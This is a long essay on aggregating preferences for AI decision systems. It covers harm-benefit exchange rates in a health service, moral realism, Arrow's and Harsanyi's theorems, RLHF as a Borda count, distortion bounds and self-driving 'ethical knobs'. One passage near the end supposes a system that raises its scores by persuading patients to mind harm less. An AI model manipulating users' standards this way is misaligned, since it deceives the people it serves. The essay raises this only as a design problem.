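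Thoma concludes that a system acting for individual users should sometimes be risk-averse, whereas one acting for designers or regulators should maximise the expected value of its goals. Programmers usually make systems maximise expected value without discussing whom they act for. In another of her examples, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two. Many drivers would stay, to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such cases, staying would kill an expected 300 people and changing lanes 200.

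The argument for the designer's view depends on how many cases there are and how large the advantage is. Thoma also considers a rescue with only a 34% chance of saving three, which saves slightly more than one person on average. Over a hundred such cases, the risky rule would have about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the cautious rule. Reducing that chance to 1% would take about 27,000 cases. The cases must also be independent. If every car runs the same software and the software underestimates the same danger, the errors will not cancel out.

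Ann's rate is 0.5, so if she has an even chance of needing the treatment, she stands to gain one unit or lose half a unit, the same odds as in Samuelson's bet. Her chance is above the formula's 33% threshold, but the formula assumes that only expected value matters to her. If she is as cautious as Samuelson's colleague, she may decline. A service that treats a hundred patients like Ann is almost certain to do more good than harm at her rate, but about fifty of them will still have an unnecessary operation. Samuelson observed that insurance reduces risk for each owner of an insurance company because the owners share the losses. Patients can't share an unnecessary operation, so repetition makes the service's total predictable without reducing any patient's own risk.

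Acting for users respects reasonable differences in attitudes to risk, and Thoma thinks it matters that users often feel responsible for what their machines do. But acting for users will almost certainly make the total outcome worse. Acting for designers or regulators avoids this problem, but it gives companies and governments control over choices that individuals used to make. Thoma thinks the right answer may vary with the context. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) makes a similar distinction between an AI agent that serves as its user's proxy and one that is an off-the-shelf tool. It adds that developers have their own interests, because a reckless agent could expose them to legal and moral liability.

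Ann and the service can disagree about whether she should have the treatment even when they agree on her rate and on every probability, so this conflict does not depend on disagreement about benefit.

### Disagreement about what the service ought to do

Ann and Cara have very different rates for their own treatment, but this alone is not a moral disagreement, because each can accept that the other's rate is right for the other. They disagree morally if Ann thinks the service ought to use B for everyone and Cara thinks it ought to use D.

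*Realism, Moral* (Sayre-McCord, 2013) defines moral realism as the view that people who make moral judgements are trying to report facts, and that some of these judgements are true. On this view, Ann and Cara can't both be right. According to the version of the argument from moral disagreement that *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023) examines, realism is false because, if it were true, people would not disagree about morality in the way they do.

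The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) traces the argument from disagreement against moral realism to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus and discusses a modern version by John Mackie. Mackie thought that moral codes reflect ways of life, so that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not because they have perceived that it is right. According to the entry, this explanation is compatible with the existence of moral facts, so the argument needs a further premise, such as that people could discover the moral facts under favourable conditions. The argument would then depend on whether disagreement persists among people who are informed, unbiased and careful.

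Realists reply that much disagreement would disappear if people were better informed and less biased. People who disagree about the death penalty often have different beliefs about its effects, and self-interest and prejudice distort other judgements. Parfit added that secular moral reasoning has a short history, so it is too early to give up on agreement. Critics of realism cite research by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett on a "culture of honor" in the American South, which permits harsh responses to minor insults. Some philosophers doubt that better information would remove this difference between South and North. Others answer that the people concerned may not have reflected systematically on their views. According to the encyclopedia, any confident estimate of how much disagreement would survive is premature.

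Relativists think that moral claims can be true, but only relative to the standards of a person or group. On the simplest version, when Ann says that the service ought to use B, she reports only that she approves of B, and when Cara says that it ought to use D, she reports only that she approves of D. Both reports can be true, so the two women do not contradict each other. A standard objection is that they plainly do disagree. More sophisticated relativists say that both women are judging the same claim, but that its truth depends on the standards of whoever assesses it. Nobody could then consistently accept both judgements.

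Expressivists hold that moral judgements express attitudes, such as desires, and do not describe facts. They can easily explain the disagreement. Ann wants the service to use B, Cara wants D, and a single threshold can't satisfy both. Each still has reason to try to persuade the other.

Some of these theories would support the stronger conclusion. Mackie held that there are no moral facts, so on his view it is false that the service morally ought to use C. A simple expressivist would say the claim is neither true nor false. But the objector would need to defend one of these theories, since disagreement about benefit does not establish either.

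### Can a test show that a system is ethical?

LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark for whether an AI system is ethical. A benchmark is a set of test cases with a method of scoring the answers. Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online game that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A manufacturer could score its cars by how closely their choices match the average response. But the responses describe what people say they want, which does not establish how cars ought to behave. LaCroix and Luccioni add that moral dilemmas are unsuitable test questions because philosophers design them to expose conflicts between theories, not to have a right answer.

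LaCroix and Luccioni argue more generally that a benchmark needs a ground truth, a set of correct answers to compare with the system's. Anyone who claims to measure ethics therefore assumes that moral facts exist and that people can know them. LaCroix and Luccioni do not deny either assumption, but they think AI researchers are not entitled to take them for granted. One reply is that a vision system can learn to recognise unicorns although unicorns do not exist. They reject this comparison because pictures of unicorns do exist and people agree about what a unicorn looks like. If there are no moral facts, a benchmark can at best measure agreement with preferences or social conventions.

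They argue that a benchmark would be impossible even if realism were true, because the world contains too many rare situations for any set of examples to cover. A chess program that meets an unfamiliar position can only lose a game, whereas a car or a medical system might kill someone. This is a good reason not to certify a system as ethical because it passed a test. It is a weaker reason to think that systems can't be compared, since most tests use a sample. If the right answers to a thousand cases were known, a test could show which of two systems got more of them right. A correct setting could also exist even if no test could identify it.

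LaCroix and Luccioni also say that even if utilitarianism were correct, a designer would have to ask "utility for whom?" Utilitarians usually answer that everyone's well-being counts, but they still have to decide whether "everyone" includes animals or future people.

They propose asking which values a system follows, and whose values those are, instead of whether the system is ethical. They regard values as plainly relative. A health service could follow this proposal by stating that it uses setting C because C is best at a rate of 1/9, and by saying who chose that rate. Their argument therefore counts against calling C "the ethical setting" without qualification, but not against calling it optimal by values the service has stated.

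### Would moral facts guarantee one best setting?

The existence of moral facts wouldn't imply that there is one correct setting, and their absence wouldn't imply that any setting is as good as another, though both sides of the dispute over realism sometimes assume so. The table compares two possible sets of values. The first fixes the exchange rate at exactly 1/9. The second permits any rate from 0.1 to 0.3, so it doesn't rank B above C or C above B.

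| | The values fix a rate of 1/9 | The values permit rates from 0.1 to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Realism:** the values hold whatever anyone thinks | C is the one correct setting | B and C are both permissible, and neither is best |
| **Relativism:** the values are those of a community | C is the one correct setting by that community's standards | B and C are both permissible by those standards, and neither is best |

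Moral realism doesn't require every moral question to have a correct answer. Enoch, in *How Is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism*, describes realism as the claim that some, not necessarily all, moral truths are objective. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some realists think vague terms or incommensurable values leave certain moral questions without a correct answer. This helps them explain some disagreement, but not all of it. If a question had no answer, careful experts would probably notice and stop defending confident answers to it, yet experts often confidently defend opposite answers.

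A relativist can also accept the left-hand column. By the standards of a community that has settled on 1/9, C is the only optimal setting, and a member who uses those standards to defend D is mistaken. Relativism leaves a different problem when a system serves people with different standards. If Ann's standards make B correct and Cara's make D correct, the service must still choose one threshold for both.

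## Can many people's preferences be combined into one setting?

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have to share one of the settings A to D. Their exchange rates are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, and the health service knows these rates exactly. The table gives each person's score for each setting, with a needed treatment worth one unit to everybody.

| Setting | Ann | Ben | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 39 | 39.8 | 113.8 |
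| B | 40 | 64 | 68.8 | 172.8 |
| C | 10 | 70 | 82 | 162 |
| D | −80 | 60 | 88 | 68 |

All three prefer B to A, so they can at least agree to reject A. If they vote on the remaining settings in pairs, C wins, because Ben and Cara prefer it to B, and Ann and Ben prefer it to D. If the service adds up their scores instead, B wins by 172.8 to 162.

That total assumes a needed treatment is worth the same to each person. But an exchange rate is only a ratio, so the service could just as well assume that an unnecessary treatment is equally bad for each person and count it as one unit. A needed treatment is then worth 2 units to Ann, 10 to Ben and 50 to Cara, and each person's new score is their old score divided by their rate.

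| Setting | Ann | Ben | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 390 | 1,990 | 2,450 |
| B | 80 | 640 | 3,440 | 4,160 |
| C | 20 | 700 | 4,100 | 4,820 |
| D | −160 | 600 | 4,400 | 4,840 |

D now wins, although nobody's preferences have changed. Each method in effect gives the group a single exchange rate. The first total uses the average of the three rates, about 0.207, which makes B best. The second uses 3/(2 + 10 + 50), or about 0.048, which makes D best. Majority voting uses the middle rate, Ben's 0.1, which makes C best. So even when the service has data on every preference, the winning setting depends on the voting rule and on how the service matches one person's scale to another's.

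### Majority voting and Arrow's theorem

List's *Social Choice Theory* defines the field as the study of collective decision procedures. It began partly with the discovery that majority preferences can contradict each other. Suppose three other patients choose among B, C and D. The first ranks them B, C, D and the second C, D, B. The third ranks them D, B, C, because she expects D to bring in money for a second clinic and C only to overload the existing one. Two of the three prefer B to C, two prefer C to D, and two prefer D to B, so whichever setting the service picks, a majority would rather have another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this "paradox of voting" in 1785.

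Ann, Ben and Cara avoid such a cycle because their preferences are single-peaked. When the settings are ordered from strictest to most lenient, each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed that when an odd number of such voters decide by majority, there is no cycle and the middle voter's favourite wins. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the preferences of Condorcet's three voters therefore can't be single-peaked under any ordering of the options. Anyone who judges A to D by the score *B* − *wH* has single-peaked preferences, since each step towards leniency adds less benefit per unit of harm than the one before. The patient who hopes for a second clinic doesn't, because she cares about something that the two counts leave out.

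Majority voting on single-peaked preferences also gives nobody a reason to misstate their rate, but adding scores can. On the second scale, Ben could get C, his favourite, by saying he would accept only five unnecessary treatments for one needed treatment, when he would really accept ten. The totals would then be 4,395 for C and 4,365 for D.

Kenneth Arrow asked whether any procedure could turn people's rankings into a group ranking without the defects of majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, he set out conditions that such a procedure might have to meet:

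- **Unrestricted domain:** it works for every combination of rankings that people could have.
- **Social ordering:** it always ranks the options from better to worse, perhaps with ties but never in a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no one person's strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

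Arrow proved that when a finite group of two or more people ranks at least three options, every procedure for combining their preferences violates at least one of the five conditions.

A service that uses majority voting because it expects single-peaked preferences gives up unrestricted domain. This is reasonable as long as everyone cares only about the two counts, but majority voting would not produce a winner for the three patients in the cycle. A service that always follows its medical director's ranking gives up non-dictatorship. One that follows a fixed guideline whatever patients want gives up weak Pareto, since it might choose A over B when everyone prefers B.

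The Borda count does not satisfy independence. In each person's ranking, a setting gets one point for every setting below it and half a point for every tie. Among A to D, B and C tie with 6 points each. When E, the setting on the older method, which C dominates, is added, C rises to 9 points and B only to 8, because all three people prefer C to E but Cara prefers E to B. Adding E breaks the tie even though nobody would choose E and nobody has changed their opinion of B or C.

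A lottery would choose a setting without producing a social ordering. The service could draw one person at random and use that person's favourite setting. Nobody would gain by lying, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this "random dictatorship" as its main example of a rule that people can't manipulate. For Ann, Ben and Cara, it would mean an equal chance of B, C and D, which gives on average 83.3 needed treatments and 186.7 unnecessary ones. C is better on both counts, so all three would prefer C for certain if they care only about expected numbers.

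Adding up scores falls outside Arrow's framework because his procedures use only rankings, which don't show how strongly anyone prefers one option or how one person's preference compares with another's. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) describes the theorem as a limit on what rankings alone allow, and credits Amartya Sen with showing that the limit changes once some comparisons between people are available.

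The theorem is about procedures that must work for any set of preferences, so it doesn't prove that a particular group lacks a good choice. Ann, Ben and Cara could settle on C without contradiction. According to the encyclopedia, Arrow called his conditions value judgements and accepted that a procedure need not always satisfy them.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi reached a more encouraging result by asking about lotteries as well as certain outcomes. His theorem relies on expected utility theory, whose axioms require a preference between lotteries to be:

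- complete, so that it ranks any two lotteries
- transitive, so that it doesn't run in circles
- independent, so that mixing the same chance of a third lottery into two others doesn't change which is better
- continuous, so that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another.

A person who satisfies these axioms acts as if they assigned each outcome a utility number and valued a lottery at the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. For example, if someone likes bananas best and coconuts least, and is indifferent between a strawberry and a coin flip between a banana and a coconut, their utility for a strawberry is halfway between their utilities for the other two.

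Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, give the theorem's three premises. Each individual's preferences satisfy the axioms. So do the preferences of a "social observer", the person or institution that judges what is better for the group. And the observer respects unanimity: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer, and if at least one person prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the observer prefers the first. It follows that the observer's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities:

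*W* = *a*₁*U*₁ + *a*₂*U*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ + *b*

The weights *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are positive, and *b* is a constant that makes no difference to any comparison.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs almost no mathematics. In a simplified version, Ann might receive an apple and Ben a strawberry. One coin toss gives both people their fruit on heads and neither anything on tails. Another gives only Ann her fruit on heads and only Ben his on tails. Each person has an even chance of their fruit either way, so both are indifferent between the tosses, and the observer must be too. The observer's average utility for "both" and "neither" therefore equals the average for "only Ann" and "only Ben". If "neither" counts as zero, the value of "both" is the value of "only Ann" plus the value of "only Ben". When Ben's outcome is fixed, the observer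 must rank lotteries over Ann's outcomes exactly as Ann does, so the value of "only Ann" is her own utility times some weight.

This argument requires that any outcome for Ann can be combined with any outcome for Ben. Harsanyi's proof relied on the same assumption without stating it. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) describes his proof as mistaken, but the theorem is sound, and later writers have proved it in several ways. Its premises also need not hold exactly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that an observer who violates unanimity only slightly must still come close to a weighted sum.

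If each person cares only about the expected number of treatments of each kind, the result means that a consistent observer uses one exchange rate for the health service. That rate is a weighted average of Ann's, Ben's and Cara's, so it lies between 0.02 and 0.5. This rules out A, which is best only above 0.6, but unanimity had already ruled it out. B, C and D are each best under some positive weights, so the theorem doesn't determine which to use.

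### Objections to the theorem

Harsanyi presented the theorem as support for utilitarianism, which gives everyone equal weight. But the weights depend on the scale chosen for each person's utility. Giving Ann, Ben and Cara weights of 1 on the second scale is the same as giving them weights of 2, 10 and 50 on the first. Harsanyi accepted in 1955 that different observers might weight people differently. He later proposed choosing the scales so that the weights were equal, but Mongin and Pivato object that no premise of the theorem justifies this step. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* derives equal weights by adding conditions, which an opponent could reject.

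Sen raised a deeper doubt about whether the theorem adds up well-being at all, since its utility numbers represent choices between lotteries and may not measure how well off anyone is. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with 0 have a total of about 3.2. Total well-being is 10 in both cases, so a utilitarian would be indifferent, but the observer in the theorem prefers the equal division. Adding utilities of this kind gives priority to the worse off, which philosophers call prioritarianism.

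Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree that Sen is right about the logic. To reach utilitarianism, Harsanyi also needs the claim that a lottery is better for someone exactly when it offers them more well-being on average. This implies that an even chance of doubling one's well-being or losing it all is as good as keeping what one has, which few people believe. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest defending the claim indirectly. If the observer is impartial between people, the theorem implies that everyone must have the same attitude to risk, and neutrality is the least arbitrary one. That seems rather weak support for such a demanding claim. Mongin and Pivato instead defend Harsanyi by arguing that although these utilities might not measure well-being, it doesn't follow that they don't. Several sets of extra axioms would give the utilities the meaning he wanted, and each should be assessed separately.

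Harsanyi's theorem implies that someone who accepts its premises and impartiality, and who is cautious about gambles with one person's well-being, should also favour more equal outcomes between people. People usually treat these questions of risk and inequality separately.

Other critics reject the premises on grounds of fairness. The parent described earlier, who would rather toss a coin for the last sweet than give it to either child, violates the independence axiom. The axiom implies that if giving the sweet to one child is as good as giving it to the other, tossing a coin is just as good as either. The economist Peter Diamond made this objection in 1967, and *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) lists him with Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal among the critics who said Harsanyi's theorem neglects equity. A defender can reply that a fair chance is part of what each child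 receives, so getting the sweet after a toss is a different outcome from being given it. This saves the axiom, but the service would then have to know how much its patients value both the treatment and the way it chose between them.

The unanimity premise has critics too. The proof requires the observer to treat "both or neither" as no better than "exactly one". Someone who cares about equality of outcomes might prefer "both or neither", because it never leaves one person with fruit and the other without. Harsanyi's defenders can answer that choosing it improves nobody's prospects. An egalitarian may reply that "exactly one" still leaves one person with less than the other after the coin lands, whatever their chances were beforehand.

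For a real health service, the most troublesome assumption may be that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Ann and Cara might both vote for a new scanner, Ann because she expects fewer unnecessary treatments and Cara because she expects it to find more disease. If their expectations are incompatible, their agreement is a weak reason to buy it. Mongin proved a general version of this problem in 1995. Suppose two people have different utilities and different probabilities, and agree about at least one pair of options. An observer who respects all their unanimous preferences must then violate at least one axiom of the version of expected utility theory that derives probabilities from a person's own choices. The five settings avoid this problem only because the example treats their numbers of needed and unnecessary treatments as known.

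### Comparing one person's gain with another's loss

To choose weights, the service needs interpersonal comparisons, which are judgements about whether a gain to one person is larger than a loss to another. Arrow thought it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's, so he admitted only rankings. His doubt is reasonable because Ann's choices for herself can't show how much she has at stake compared with Cara. Ann's rate of 0.5 might mean that she finds unnecessary treatment dreadful, or that needed treatment matters less to her than to other people. She would also make the same choices if every number on her scale were ten times larger.

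*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) similarly concludes that many of the best-known ways of adding expected utilities, including Harsanyi's, are the same sum with different units. The health service's two totals differed in the same way.

One popular method scores each person's worst available option at 0 and their best at 1, then adds up the scores. Among A to D, C wins with a total of 2.63 to B's 2.41. The method treats everyone as having equally much at stake, so a mild preference can count as much as a matter of life and death. The result also depends on which options are available. If the service adds the option of treating no one, B wins with 2.696 to C's 2.682. Treating no one is nobody's favourite, but it is now the worst option for Ben and Cara, so their scales cover a wider range. This change of winner violates the independence condition again.

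The same choice of units arises in practical systems. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) combines stakeholders' views by averaging their weights. It treats each person's weights as an arrow and scales all the arrows to the same length before averaging them. The paper acknowledges that the method requires a common scaling and that other scalings are possible. For Ann, Ben and Cara, the method gives a rate of about 0.196, which leads to setting B. If the service counted unnecessary treatments in hundreds, the method would give a rate of about 0.051 per treatment, which leads to setting C.

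Harsanyi had another way of setting the weights. He imagined an observer with an equal chance of being each member of the group, with that person's circumstances and tastes. This observer would give everyone's utility equal weight. But the observer has to compare being Ann, with Ann's dislike of needless treatment, to being Cara, with Cara's fear of missed disease. The argument assumes that such interpersonal comparisons can be made and doesn't explain how. People can empathise to some extent, but Mongin and Pivato doubt that anyone could take on every relevant feature of Cleopatra or Shakespeare.

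Harsanyi also argued that people can't avoid comparing one person's gains with another's. A rational person who lacks evidence still has to act as if hypotheses had probabilities. Similarly, an official who satisfies Harsanyi's premises has to act as if one patient's gain were some multiple of another's. This is persuasive as a description of what officials do, but it doesn't show that any particular multiple is correct.

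We can often tell who is worse off, but not by how much. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare this to moving boxes. If one box fits through a door and another doesn't, the second is bigger, but "twice the size" could refer to length, surface area or volume. Such limited comparisons can support a rule that favours the worst off, but not one that adds up everyone's welfare.

Rough comparisons of gains and losses can also be enough to reject some options. On the first scale, the sum favours D only if a needed treatment is worth more than sixteen times as much to Cara as to Ann or Ben. The second total favours D because it makes a needed treatment worth 25 times as much to Cara as to Ann. Someone unsure whether the true figure is one or five, but confident that it is below sixteen, can reject D. If a needed treatment is worth at most twice as much to any of the three as to any other, the group's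 rate lies between about 0.15 and 0.28, and only B and C remain. The service would still have to choose between B and C, but it would not have to treat all comparisons between people as equally arbitrary.

### Systems that learn from many people's comparisons

AI developers run into these problems when they train one model on the judgements of many people. In an early discussion, *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), Eckersley set Arrow's theorem aside because he thought AI systems might not be subject to its constraints, such as the ban on comparing people's preferences. He was more worried by impossibility theorems in population ethics. It seems no worse to add people with good lives to a population while making everyone already in it better off. It also seems no worse to replace a very unequal population with an equal one of the same size, if the better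 off lose little enough compared with what the rest gain. Yet such steps can lead from a small, very happy population to a huge one whose lives are barely worth living, which most people would consider worse than the original one.

Eckersley concluded that systems making high-stakes decisions about lives should be able to treat some comparisons as uncertain, rather than have an objective function that ranks every outcome. He proved that making only one comparison in such a cycle uncertain is not enough. In the three patients' cycle, suppose the service leaves B and C unranked but still ranks C above D and D above B. Transitivity then ranks C above B, so at least two comparisons must be uncertain. But neither the population theorems nor Campbell's proof about harm applies to a health service's choice for its present patients.

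Eckersley's dismissal of Arrow now looks premature, because the standard method of training language models collects very little beyond rankings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each response a score *r*, so that the chance of response *x* beating response *y* is

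σ(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*))

This is called the Bradley–Terry model. Finally, they train the language model to produce high-scoring responses without moving too far from its original behaviour.

The procedure treats disagreement between annotators as noise around a shared opinion. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that when annotators actually hold different opinions, the fitted scores rank responses exactly as the Borda count does, by how often each one beats a randomly drawn alternative. This result assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each response. It holds because the best-fitting scores make each response's predicted average win rate equal its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate.

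The learned scores therefore inherit the Borda count's dependence on irrelevant alternatives. How two answers rank can depend on which other answers were in the sample, as the ranking of B and C depended on E. Halpern and colleagues consider near-duplicates a particular danger, since a language model may phrase one answer in many ways and so give it more influence. The Borda count also favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be one reason why some models feel like "the safe average", apart from any deliberate safety training. Many developers first replace the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority's choice, which changes the rule again. The scores then rank answers by how many pairwise contests they win, so C, which only tied with B under the Borda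 count, would come first.

A score also can't represent a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, for preferences of a general kind, the probability of a majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of annotators grows. Preferences with a simple structure, like those of Ann, Ben and Cara, are an exception. It is an empirical question how far people's opinions of chatbot answers have such a structure.

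A reward model fitted to many people's preferences can rank one response above another that everyone prefers. Reward models usually score a response by its features, so they can't give every response an independent score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a theorem by Ge and colleagues (2024) about scores that are weighted sums of features. It shows that a broad class of standard fitting methods produces such a ranking for some sets of voters. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) points out that this result assumes a finite group of voters and a fixed set of comparisons, so it may not apply to training on large, fresh samples.

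### How much can pooled comparisons lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility can be lost by learning from comparisons instead of utilities. It defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method learns. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means users might get only a third of the benefit they could have had.

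Their model gives each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. A user prefers *x* to *y* with probability σ(*β*(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))), where *β* is the same for everyone and measures how reliably choices follow utilities. At *β* = 5, a user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time, while a user whose utilities differ by only 0.1 does so 62% of the time. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

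(*β*/2) × (1 + e^(−*β*))/(1 − e^(−*β*))

even with unlimited users. This is about 1.08 at *β* = 1, 2.5 at *β* = 5 and 5 at *β* = 10.

The proof describes a population whose comparisons don't reveal the best response. For example, at *β* = 5, suppose 20% of users value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority nearly always votes for the special response, and the majority votes against it only slightly more often than not, so it wins about half its contests, as does every other response. The special response gives an average utility of 0.2 and the others only 0.08, but a method that uses only the comparisons can't tell which response is special, and with many responses it is unlikely to guess correctly.

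More comparisons from each user might reveal the pattern, because the same people would keep voting for the same response. For that case, Gölz and colleagues prove the bound only for methods, including RLHF, that give little probability to a response that loses to every other. If a developer could question each user at length and keep each person's answers separate, the developer could recover the utilities and the distortion could fall to 1.

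RLHF produces more distortion than the bound requires. When training doesn't limit how far the model can move from its original behaviour, the distortion is at least about *β* for large *β*, which is twice the unavoidable amount, and at most the square of the expression above. When training must keep the model close to its original behaviour, the distortion can grow exponentially with *β*.

An example with three responses shows how this happens. At *β* = 5, suppose 2.5% of users value response *b* at 1 and both *a* and *c* at 0, while everyone else values *c* at 1, *a* at 0.2 and *b* at 0. Nearly all the comparisons set *a* or *b* against *c*. Both usually lose, but *b* wins slightly more often because a few users strongly prefer it, so it gets a higher score than *a*. If the original model almost never produces *c*, training can't raise its probability by much, and the choice is effectively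 between *a* and *b*. RLHF then favours *b*, although *a* would give nearly eight times as much utility on average.

A method called Nash learning from human feedback avoids this failure. It looks for a lottery over responses that wins at least as often as it loses against any other permitted lottery, without assigning scores. In the three patients' cycle, this lottery would give B, C and D equal chances. For Ann, Ben and Cara, it would always pick C. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion never exceeds the unavoidable bound, with or without the limit on how far the model can move.

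These are worst cases, and real losses may be much smaller. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then checked the results against ratings they had held back. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.08 with a method that can serve groups differently. This is a mild test, since people seldom disagree about coffee as deeply as about politics or medical risk.

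Distortion also depends on comparing utilities between people, and those comparisons can't be verified from the data. It averages utilities across users and assumes that *β* is the same for all of them. A user who picks their favourite of two answers 99% of the time then counts as having ten times as much at stake as one who does so 62% of the time. But the second user may care just as much and find the two answers harder to tell apart.

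## Would a separate setting for each person solve the problem?

The health service has trouble choosing a setting for Ann, Ben and Cara because all three have to share it. The service could instead ask each patient for an exchange rate and apply that patient's own threshold probability. This rule is still a single configuration, because it fully specifies how the system decides. The patient's rate is one more input, like their age or test results.

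Suppose the service looks after three groups of 1,000 people, one with Ann's rate, one with Ben's and one with Cara's. Under the personal rule, Ann's group gets setting B, Ben's gets C and Cara's gets D, with scores of 40, 70 and 88. No shared setting gives any group a higher score, and every shared setting gives at least one group a lower one. The personal rule therefore wins however the service adds up the scores, even though the choice of units decided the winner when everyone had to share a setting. If a needed treatment counts as one unit for everybody, the personal rule beats the best shared setting by 198 to 172.8. If an unnecessary treatment counts as one unit instead, it wins by 5,180 to 4,840.

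Nobody gains by lying about their rate either. A patient who understates it will get treatments that they themselves consider not worth the risk.

Giving each person a separate setting is a good reply to the objection from perspective, because one configuration can then be best by each person's own measure. But it assumes that each person's treatment affects only that person, and that everyone understands the choice and has a stable rate to report.

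### When the personal rule fails

The three groups would receive 810 treatments in total. If the clinic can provide only 600, the service has to refuse 210. Moving Cara's group from D to C would cut exactly that many, including 10 that were needed. Moving Ann's group to A and Ben's to B would cut only 185, including 45 that were needed. Cara's group therefore seems the obvious one to cut, but its members could reasonably ask why they should bear the whole shortage, so the service again has to compare one person's loss with another's.

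Scarcity also gives people a reason to lie. Suppose the clinic gives its places to the patients who would benefit most according to the rates they state. A patient with a 20% chance of needing treatment and a rate of 0.1 has an expected net benefit of 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.12. The patient can raise this figure to 0.2 and move up the queue by claiming not to mind unnecessary treatment at all.

Separate settings do not satisfy people who care how the service treats others. If Ann thinks the service should use setting B for everyone, getting B for her own group isn't enough.

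A subtler problem is that a system trained to maximise people's scores by their current standards could succeed by persuading them to mind harm less. Lowering anyone's rate raises the score of every setting that does some harm. At Ann's rate of 0.5, the best available score is 40, but if the system talked her into adopting Cara's rate of 0.02, the best score by her new standards would be 88. A designer could prevent this by using the rate each patient gave before talking to the system. But some patients' first answers rest on mistakes about the treatment, and a system that corrected those mistakes would be right to use the new answer. The designer therefore needs a way to distinguish informing people from manipulating them, and the exchange rate doesn't provide one.

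The rule also works only if each person has a stable rate. But as an earlier section described, illness may change a person's rate, and some people have no exact rate to give.

### An ethical control for cars

Self-driving cars are a harder test because the passenger's choice affects people who never agreed to it. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposes letting the passenger decide how the car should behave when it can't avoid killing someone. In the simple version, the knob has three modes. In altruistic mode the car sacrifices its passenger to save others, in egoistic mode it sacrifices others to save its passenger, and in impartial mode it minimises the number of deaths.

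Real crashes involve probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous knob. The passenger chooses a weight *x* between 0 and 1 for their own life, which leaves 1 − *x* for another person's. Suppose that swerving would kill the passenger with probability *p*, and driving on would kill a pedestrian with probability *q*. The car swerves if

*x* × *p* < (1 − *x*) × *q*

The passenger's life counts *x*/(1 − *x*) times as much as the pedestrian's, which is 1.5 times as much at *x* = 0.6. If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.9, the car compares 0.30 with 0.36 and swerves. If *q* is 0.7, it compares 0.30 with 0.28 and drives on, although a car that weighted both lives equally would have swerved.

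Contissa and colleagues support the proposal with a legal argument. A human driver who kills several pedestrians to save their own life may escape punishment under the defence of necessity. A programmer who builds the same choice into a car is not in danger, so the defence is doubtful at best. The knob gives the decision to someone whose life is at stake. Contissa and colleagues also expect people to accept self-driving cars more readily if they can choose a setting that fits their convictions.

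With the knob at *x* = 0.95, the car will kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal, and they want each legal system to decide how much selfishness it will accept. To make the car swerve in this case, the law would have to keep *x* below about 0.91, the point at which the passenger's life counts ten times as much as the pedestrian's. Owners who choose selfish settings might also have to pay higher insurance premiums, which would deter the rich less than the poor.

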